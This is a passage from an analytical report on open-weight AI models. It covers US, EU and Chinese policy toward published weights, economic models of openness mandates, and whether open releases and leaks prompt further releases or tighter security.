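On the day of the letter, Tom Uren wrote that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). It had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Zhou describes a milder approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open models.

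The government's voluntary framework for testing new models before release also did not restrict published weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release. The letter may have contributed to this, but the administration was also trying to preserve a fragile trade truce with China, which would have been reason enough to avoid a ban.

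In November officials were discussing a weaker measure that would make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They hoped to discourage use through embarrassment, without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Qwen, replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones through American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

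Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee published the findings of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They also cited public reports that an attacker had broken into several South Korean banks using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models are in use, and punishing illicit distillation.

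### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, these developers have had to adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but not from the other two.

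The exemption does not cover models that the developer charges for, as *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes. It also does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce the dangers, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

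That threshold measures training computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate it would reach the threshold only after training on about 42 trillion tokens, nearly three times what Meta used for Llama 3. A model can therefore be good at hacking and still fall below the threshold, in which case the rules apply only if the Commission designates it.

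The Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not affect copies already downloaded. Most people who adapt a model escape the Act's duties, because the Commission's guidelines make them responsible only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and they use a tiny fraction of that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes more generally that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall.

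### China's support and its possible limits

Chinese policy still favours openness. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that when Xi Jinping spoke in support of open source in July, he also warned about how fast AI was advancing.

By then, China's Commerce Ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). FDD (2026), an American policy institute, reported that the proposals covered both open and closed models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring for stronger ones. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reported that a panel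 of Chinese legal scholars had suggested keeping the most sensitive models inside the country.

These remained proposals as of 20 November, when the House committee's report described them as something Beijing had reportedly considered. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that China's government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it must have considered the risk acceptable. Zhipu and Moonshot have since published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the government had not changed its mind by early November.

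### The openness trap

A law could also require openness instead of limiting it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might leave users worse off. Its economic model covers two periods and includes an established developer, a company that turns that developer's AI model into an application, and a rival developer that enters in the second period.

Openness means anything that makes a model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools. It lowers the application company's costs, but it also helps the company switch to the rival later, because some of the tools and methods carry over. Experience has the opposite effect. The more the company uses the first model, the better it becomes at adapting that model in particular. It stays with the first developer if:

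strength of learning × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

The developer can keep this customer by charging a low fee at first, which encourages use, and stopping just short of full openness. If a law requires full openness, the customer will leave in the second period whatever the developer charges. The developer then has no reason to keep the fee low, so it raises the fee while it still has the customer.

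The table applies the formulas to illustrative numbers from Xu and colleagues, with a learning strength of 0.26. Total benefit is users' benefit plus the profits of all three companies.

| | No mandate | Full-openness mandate |
|---|---|---|
| First-period fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| Quality of the application, first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Quality of the application, second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
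| Users' benefit, both periods | 106.6 | 103.8 |
| Total benefit, both periods | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The mandate makes the model slightly more open and five times as expensive. The application improves in the second period, when the company switches to the rival, but not enough to offset the loss in the first. Xu and colleagues call this outcome an openness trap.

With these numbers, the trap appears only if the learning strength is between about 0.257 and 0.267. Just below that range, the mandate increases the total benefit. Above it, the developer could keep the customer even at full openness. The analysis does not cover that case.

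The result also assumes that the developer can choose only between two fixed fees, that the competing models are about equally capable, and that experience with one is useless for the other. Xu and colleagues find that the trap can disappear if some of that experience carries over. A more doubtful assumption is that the developer still sets the price of its service when the model is fully open. Other companies can host such a model, so a developer that raised its fee fivefold would lose customers to them.

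None of the governments covered here requires full openness. The EU's documentation requirements are much narrower, and some of the information goes only to regulators and business customers, so it doesn't necessarily help rivals. The trap is therefore a stronger argument against a broad openness mandate than against the current rules.

### Developers that aim for the threshold

Qiu and colleagues studied a law that lets developers choose how open to be but penalises those whose openness falls below a set threshold. This is close to the EU's approach if the penalty represents the cost of the duties that open models avoid.

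In their model, a developer and a specialist company agree how to share revenue. The developer then picks a level of openness from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper and shifts hosting costs to it. The developer gives up licence income in return for a better reputation. Whether it complies depends on the size of the penalty:

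smallest effective penalty = threshold × (licence income lost + cost of release − value of reputation − hosting costs saved)

Suppose the amounts in brackets, which are for a fully open model, are $60 million, $100 million, $12 million and $6 million, for a net total of $142 million. The penalty must then be about $43 million to make the developer meet a threshold of 0.3, and about $114 million for a threshold of 0.8. If the penalty is $60 million, the developer will open its model to exactly 0.3 under the lower threshold, but will keep it closed and pay the penalty under the higher one. A more demanding definition of "open source" can therefore produce less openness, and a severe enough combination of threshold and penalty makes the developer withdraw the model.

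The better the model, the more licence income the developer would lose, so the larger the penalty has to be. For weak models, a well-chosen rule can benefit both companies, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase the revenue they share.

These results come from a model that treats openness as a single number and assumes that a fully open developer earns only reputation. Moonshot charges for hosting K3 and Meta charges large companies for licences, so real developers may need less incentive to release their models openly. The model also leaves out competing developers and, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, safety risks. Still, it suggests that the EU exemption will not lead anyone to publish a leading closed model, because writing documentation costs very little compared with the income at stake. The exemption might affect the licence a company chooses for a small model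 it already planned to publish.

### Which way restrictions push

Restrictions that apply only to closed models push users towards open ones. The June order did this for 18 days, probably too short a time to move many customers permanently, but it gave every company that depends on Claude a reason to keep an open model as a backup. Rules that exempt published weights can also push developers to publish theirs. Under an American rule of January 2025, models trained on American-controlled chips came under export controls unless their weights were public. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries an incentive to publish. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

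Limits on publishing model weights shift activity towards closed models. If China stopped the release of its best weights abroad, the rest of the world would lose its main source of strong open base models. Making hosts liable for the models they distribute would have a similar effect on large models but would hardly affect small ones.

If users have a good substitute, restricting only Chinese models mostly changes which country their open models come from. In November the House committees found that the United States had no open model that could compete on both price and performance, so a ban then would have sent some users to closed models. Better American releases, such as Amazon's Ergo in December, make it more likely that users would switch to American open models instead. A disclosure rule would probably have the same effect on a smaller scale, mainly at well-known companies that fear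 bad publicity. Conversely, Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect users around the world to Chinese models.

Chip controls can delay Chinese models, both open and closed, but they also give a company short of chips a reason to publish its weights. GLM-5.2 was reportedly trained entirely on Huawei's chips. If so, the controls no longer prevent a Chinese company from building a strong open model, though they may still limit the number and size of the models it can build.

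## Does each release make the next more likely?

Some releases of AI models probably prompted others, but it is doubtful that they prompt enough to sustain open development without the money that companies and governments provide for their own reasons. A popular view is that open development sustains itself, because each public model helps people build the next. The investor Tunguz (2026) describes "a repeating cycle" in which closed models pull ahead, open ones catch up and the whole market speeds up.

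### A claim that can fail

Almost any two releases in the same month can look like cause and effect, so the claim that open development is self-reinforcing needs a strict definition. Here it means that each release or leak raises the rate of later releases enough for them to continue without outside support, such as advertising income, chip sales or state funding.

Mathematicians call such a chain a branching process and use the same mathematics for epidemics. Let m be the average number of further releases that one release prompts. Each of those prompts m more, and so on:

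total that follows = m + m² + m³ + … = m ÷ (1 − m), if m is below 1

If m is 0.5, one release leads to one more on average before the chain dies out. If m is 0.8, it leads to four. If m is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the process, on average, sustains itself.

Outside support keeps starting new chains. Suppose companies publish s models a month for reasons unrelated to earlier releases. In the long run, the monthly total is:

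releases per month = s ÷ (1 − m)

If s is 10 and m is 0.5, developers publish 20 models a month. If outside support doubles s to 20, they publish 40, even though each release prompts no more successors than before. Growth in the number of releases is therefore weak evidence of self-reinforcement.

The count of later releases should include only newly trained base models, because people who make derivatives eventually need a better base. It should also leave out releases that would have happened anyway. If a company moves a model's release from September to July, the public gets it sooner, but the number of models stays the same.

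### The Google memo

A Google engineer made an early and forceful argument that each release makes the next more likely. In April 2023, a month after LLaMA leaked, the engineer circulated a document called "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors out. Bloomberg identified the engineer as Luke Sernau, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). The document then leaked too, and the research firm SemiAnalysis published it in May with a note that the firm disagreed with it (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*).

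Sernau argued that improvements to an open model accumulate. One person teaches it to follow instructions, and others add dialogue or tool use. Each addition cost about $100 with LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method, and usually took less than a day. A company that trains a new model from scratch loses all these additions. Sernau therefore expected many quick improvements to small models to outweigh the advantage of starting with a large one, and thought Google should focus more on models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

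That forecast was mostly wrong. The strongest open models of 2026, such as Kimi K3, are very large ones that well-funded companies trained themselves. Additions also combine less well than Sernau hoped. When Hitit, Girrbach and Akata merged public fine-tuned models, the most reliable method improved on the base model by less than 1% on average.

Sernau also overestimated how close the small models already were to ChatGPT. As evidence, the memo cited Koala, a Berkeley chatbot that users rated at least as good as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. The following month, Gudibande and colleagues showed that raters often mistook a confident style for ability.

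Two other predictions are harder to judge. Sernau wrote that open alternatives would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's models. That had not happened by December 2026, but he set no deadline. He also predicted in the memo that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one were "comparable in quality". Businesses still spend far more on closed models, but the best closed models are better than the best open ones, so that condition has not quite been met.

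Sernau was more accurate about companies. In his memo, he called Meta the "one clear winner" of its own leak because outsiders were improving its design for free, and he urged Google to publish some small models. Google did so in February 2024 with Gemma and kept its largest models closed. There is no evidence that the memo influenced the decision.

The memo's timeline is also weak evidence that one release leads to another. It lists nine developments in the six weeks after the leak. Only one, from the chip company Cerebras, involved training new base models, and those used GPT-3's design, not LLaMA's. The other eight adapted existing models or made LLaMA run on cheaper machines. The timeline shows that a leak can quickly prompt a lot of fine-tuning, but it can't rule out a slower effect on new base models, because six weeks is too short to train a competitive one from scratch.

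### What encourages the next release

Work on one model can carry over to another. In April 2023 the volunteer project Open Assistant published a set of conversations for training chatbots. Its members used the data to fine-tune both LLaMA and Pythia, a model anyone could use legally. Developers who had learned their methods on the leaked LLaMA could therefore continue with an openly released model.

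People who learn to adapt open models also become customers. Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning these models, and *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that it earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In July 2026 the company published its own base model, Inkling, which Brand and Lambert ranked as the best US open-weight model at the time. This is the most complete case on record of open releases leading to another, because other companies' open models created a business that then produced a new one. Thinking Machines had also raised a lot of money from investors, so the fine-tuning business did not fund Inkling by itself.

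Competitors may feel they have to offer equally generous terms. Tencent released the previous version of its Hy3 model under a restrictive licence and the new version under the permissive Apache licence. Brand and Lambert don't report Tencent's reasons, but a developer whose model is not the strongest has little to gain from terms that drive users to other models.

Releases can win political support too. On 27 July 2026, the day the K3 weights came out, Nvidia presented an alliance for open and secure AI with 37 founding members, according to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (*哎呀，一般一般，全球第三*, 2026). Jin and colleagues mention a programme at the American Department of Energy that promotes open models for science. But K3 also revived calls for a ban. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) links Washington's concern to the growing use of Chinese models abroad, so a successful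 release can also lead to restrictions.

### What holds it back

Training a strong model still costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in total, according to Brand and Lambert. In 2024 Lambert would have predicted that rising costs would soon force laboratories to merge or give up. Instead, by August 2026 more companies were training strong models, and more of them were publishing the weights. Cost limits who can take part, but demand for AI has so far attracted new developers faster than cost has forced developers out.

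The need for income affects the terms and timing of a release. Kevin Xu and Graham Webster, whom Brand and Lambert quote, point out that the American government has little control over a free download but could forbid American companies to sign the commercial agreements with Moonshot that K3's licence requires.

Moonshot also waited about ten days between launching K3 as a service and publishing the weights, whereas Chinese companies had usually done both on the same day, according to 南风窗. During such a delay, only the developer can host the model, and this is when interest is highest. Alibaba and Zhipu waited too that August, although Zhipu gave safety as its reason.

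Safety concerns could discourage open releases more as models improve. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber ability. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model, some of which work only while the developer runs it. A company with similar rules would find it very hard to justify publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

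### A steady gap without self-reinforcement

If each open release made the next much more likely, open developers should speed up and the gap between open and closed models should shrink, unless closed developers sped up too. A simpler explanation for a steady gap is that open developers learn from closed models and have more to learn when they are further behind.

Let G be the gap in index points. Closed developers improve by c points a month, and open developers improve by a points through their own work. Open developers also learn from closed models, at a rate k for each point of the gap:

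monthly change in the gap = c − a − k × G

The gap settles where this change is zero:

G = (c − a) ÷ k

With c at 2, a at 1.2 and k at 0.1, the gap settles at 8 points. Halving k doubles the gap to 16. With k at 0.1, when a new closed model pushes the gap above its usual level, about a tenth of the excess disappears each month, so the excess halves in around seven months. The equation describes only the average. Real gaps move in jumps because developers improve the public frontier only when they release something, and Mozilla writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

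Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points and four months in early 2026, which matches this example. The match proves nothing, because a and k are assumed values, chosen to produce it. Nobody has measured either. Very different assumptions give the same gap:

| Open developers' own progress (a) | Rate of learning from closed models (k) | Steady gap | Gap six months after learning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
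| 0 | 0.25 | 8 points | 20 points |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | 8 points | 12.8 points |
| 1.6 | 0.05 | 8 points | 10.4 points |

In the first row, open developers contribute nothing of their own, while in the last they make most of their progress themselves. A researcher who sees only a steady gap of 8 points cannot tell these situations apart.

If open developers could no longer learn from closed models, the effect on their progress would show how much they rely on that learning to keep up. Anthropic's stronger defences against distillation may provide part of such a test, but developers can also learn from competitors by reading papers, hiring people and copying features they can see. To attribute a widening gap between open and closed models to the defences, researchers would need to see it widen for several months after the change, and by more than a few strong closed releases could explain.

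Self-reinforcement would raise *a* in the equation. If *a* rose from 1.2 to 1.6, the gap would settle at 4 points instead of 8. The measured lag has gone up and down since DeepSeek R1 without a reliable trend, which gives the strict claim little support. This doesn't refute the claim, because a rise in *c* from 2 to 2.4 would bring the gap back to 8. Open releases might speed up both sides, since closed developers can use open tools and research.

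### Releases in reply to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best candidate for a release caused by another, DeepSeek's R1. It was OpenAI's first open-weight language model release in more than five years, and Sam Altman began speaking more favorably about open source soon after R1 came out, which suggests a connection. But other strong open models came out in the seven months between R1 and gpt-oss, so R1 may be only part of the reason.

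The case is weaker for the American releases of late 2025. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* (2025) describes new models in the Granite, OLMo, Trinity and Nemotron families as a counteroffensive against Chinese developers. But only Trinity was a new family. IBM, Ai2 and Nvidia were continuing the Granite, OLMo and Nemotron families, which they had started before R1.

Chinese developers have also released models in quick succession. Willison (2025) listed Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, five Qwen models between 21 and 30 July, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 on 28 July. No company could have trained the later models in the two or three weeks after K2, so K2 could at most have influenced when they came out. The five Qwen variants also came from one company, so they should not count as five separate responses to K2.

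The companies may have been aiming for the same date. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference, China's main annual AI conference, opened in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. A year later Moonshot launched K3 just before the conference, and Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) includes a photograph of the K3 stand there. A shared deadline produces a cluster of releases even if no developer reacts to another.

### Releases in reply to Kimi K3

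Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) mentioned Inkling among the ways American companies were fighting back in the week of K3's launch. Inkling came out on 15 July, a day before K3, so it could not have been a response to K3, though it may have been a response to Chinese competition in general.

Alibaba is a better example. It previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after K3's launch, so it must have trained the model before it saw K3. But if K3 prompted Alibaba's later decision to publish the weights, K3 still led to an extra open release.

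DeepSeek updated its V4-Flash model on 31 July, four days after the K3 weights came out. Brand and Lambert connect the update with OpenAI's 80% price cut on its smallest model the day before. The new V4-Flash offered better performance for the money. If the update was a response to anything, it may have been to a closed competitor's price cut rather than to the K3 release.

Meta published Muse Glimmer two weeks after the K3 weights. In an accompanying 6,500-word essay, Zuckerberg presented American open models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). But he had already promised new open models in April, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). K3 may still have affected the timing or encouraged Meta to promise a larger model as well. Meta distilled Glimmer from Muse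 Spark, which was closed at the time, so this open release depended directly on a closed model.

Replies to R1 and K3 cannot give a fair estimate of m, because these are among the most famous open models ever released, and most releases get no visible reply. Suppose developers publish 20 base models in three months. One prompts three further releases, and the other 19 prompt five between them. Then m is 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4, and each release leads to about 0.7 more in total, including indirect ones. An observer who looked only at the famous model would put m at 3 and conclude that releases would keep multiplying.

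An estimate of m could also count the same reply twice. Meta named both DeepSeek and Moonshot as competitors, so Glimmer can't count as one full release prompted by each. Nobody appears to have estimated m in a way that deals with these problems.

### When a leading developer steps back

Meta's move towards closed models tested whether open development depended on one company. Critics had alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then reorganised its AI work and bought a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion, before launching Muse Spark, a closed model.

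Open development grew even though Meta published few leading open language models in the year to March 2026. Total downloads of such models rose sixfold in that year, according to Lambert and Brand. Interconnects AI described Nvidia as arguably the leading open developer in the United States after Llama 4. New models also came from less expected companies. In the summer of 2026, the Chinese delivery company Meituan published one with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on Huawei's chips, and the Korean company Motif previewed one with 314 billion.

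So open development can survive the partial withdrawal of its best-known supplier. This does not show that it can sustain itself, because most of the replacements had outside support. Nvidia earns its money from chips, Meituan from deliveries and Alibaba largely from online shopping. Public money paid for Switzerland's Apertus, which got a new version that summer. In the branching formula, these developers mainly raise s, the number of releases that would happen anyway. Testing the strict claim would require a period in which such support fell in many places at once, and there has not been one since 2022.

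### When success leads a company to close

The branching formula uses a fixed m, but success can change a developer's willingness to publish. Habibi found that a developer was less likely to publish a model that was far ahead of the best open one. If that holds generally, a chain of releases weakens when it produces such a model, because the developer is less likely to release it.

Licences show the same pattern. Epoch AI classified Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, as having open weights without restrictions on use. Three months later, Moonshot came much closer to the frontier with K3 and required large commercial users to sign agreements. Tencent, which was further behind, loosened its terms.

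Alibaba kept its Max models closed both before and after Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads, so Qwen's popularity neither started nor ended the practice.

Success does not always have this effect. Jin and colleagues report that Zhipu and Moonshot moved from a mixture of open and closed models to more open strategies as they grew. A popular model can also give a company short of chips a reason to publish, as Scientific American pointed out about K3. But Moonshot had announced its plan to publish before demand exceeded its computing capacity, so the shortage made the plan more useful without causing it.

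### Whether leaks led developers to open up

Llama 2 is the only prominent case of a developer publishing its next main model on freer terms after a leak. Meta did this despite some pressure to be more restrictive. In June 2023, six weeks before the release, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg criticising the way LLaMA had spread. Meta had already published model weights before LLaMA, so the leak probably strengthened an existing policy.

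The other developers did not follow Meta's example. NovelAI sold its next image generators as closed products. Mistral continued to release both open and closed models, launching a closed flagship less than a month after the Miqu leak and publishing a larger Mixtral model in April 2024. Anthropic kept Claude Code proprietary.

Leaked code might also encourage competitors to publish theirs. SpaceXAI released the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, less than four months after the Claude Code leak. Axios presented the release as part of a wider push for openness and did not connect it with the leak. OpenAI's Codex was already open, which is a more direct competitive reason for the release.

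### Whether leaks led developers to guard their weights

Developers have tightened their security since 2024, but the reasons they give have little to do with past leaks. That year the American research institute RAND published a report on how to protect models from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights and proposed five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. The main worry was that future models would be valuable enough for a government to steal.

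Anthropic strengthened the protection of its model weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it did this because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. One measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are very large files, the limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

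An open release seems to have influenced OpenAI more than any leak has. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up its security programme after DeepSeek published its model that January, because it suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. A release can therefore encourage a competitor to become more secretive and also to publish something, and OpenAI did both in 2025.

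The two Claude Code leaks, 13 months apart, suggest that a company does not always learn enough from a mistake. But code that a company sends to customers is harder to protect than weights that never leave its servers, so these leaks are weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards Claude's weights.

Known leaks of model weights have not become more frequent, although they should have if each leak made the next more likely. Since Miqu in January 2024, the only notable confirmed leak has been Llama 3.1, which spread slightly before its official release. Better security or luck may explain this. Some thefts may also be unknown, since a thief who wanted to use stolen weights privately would have no reason to post them online.
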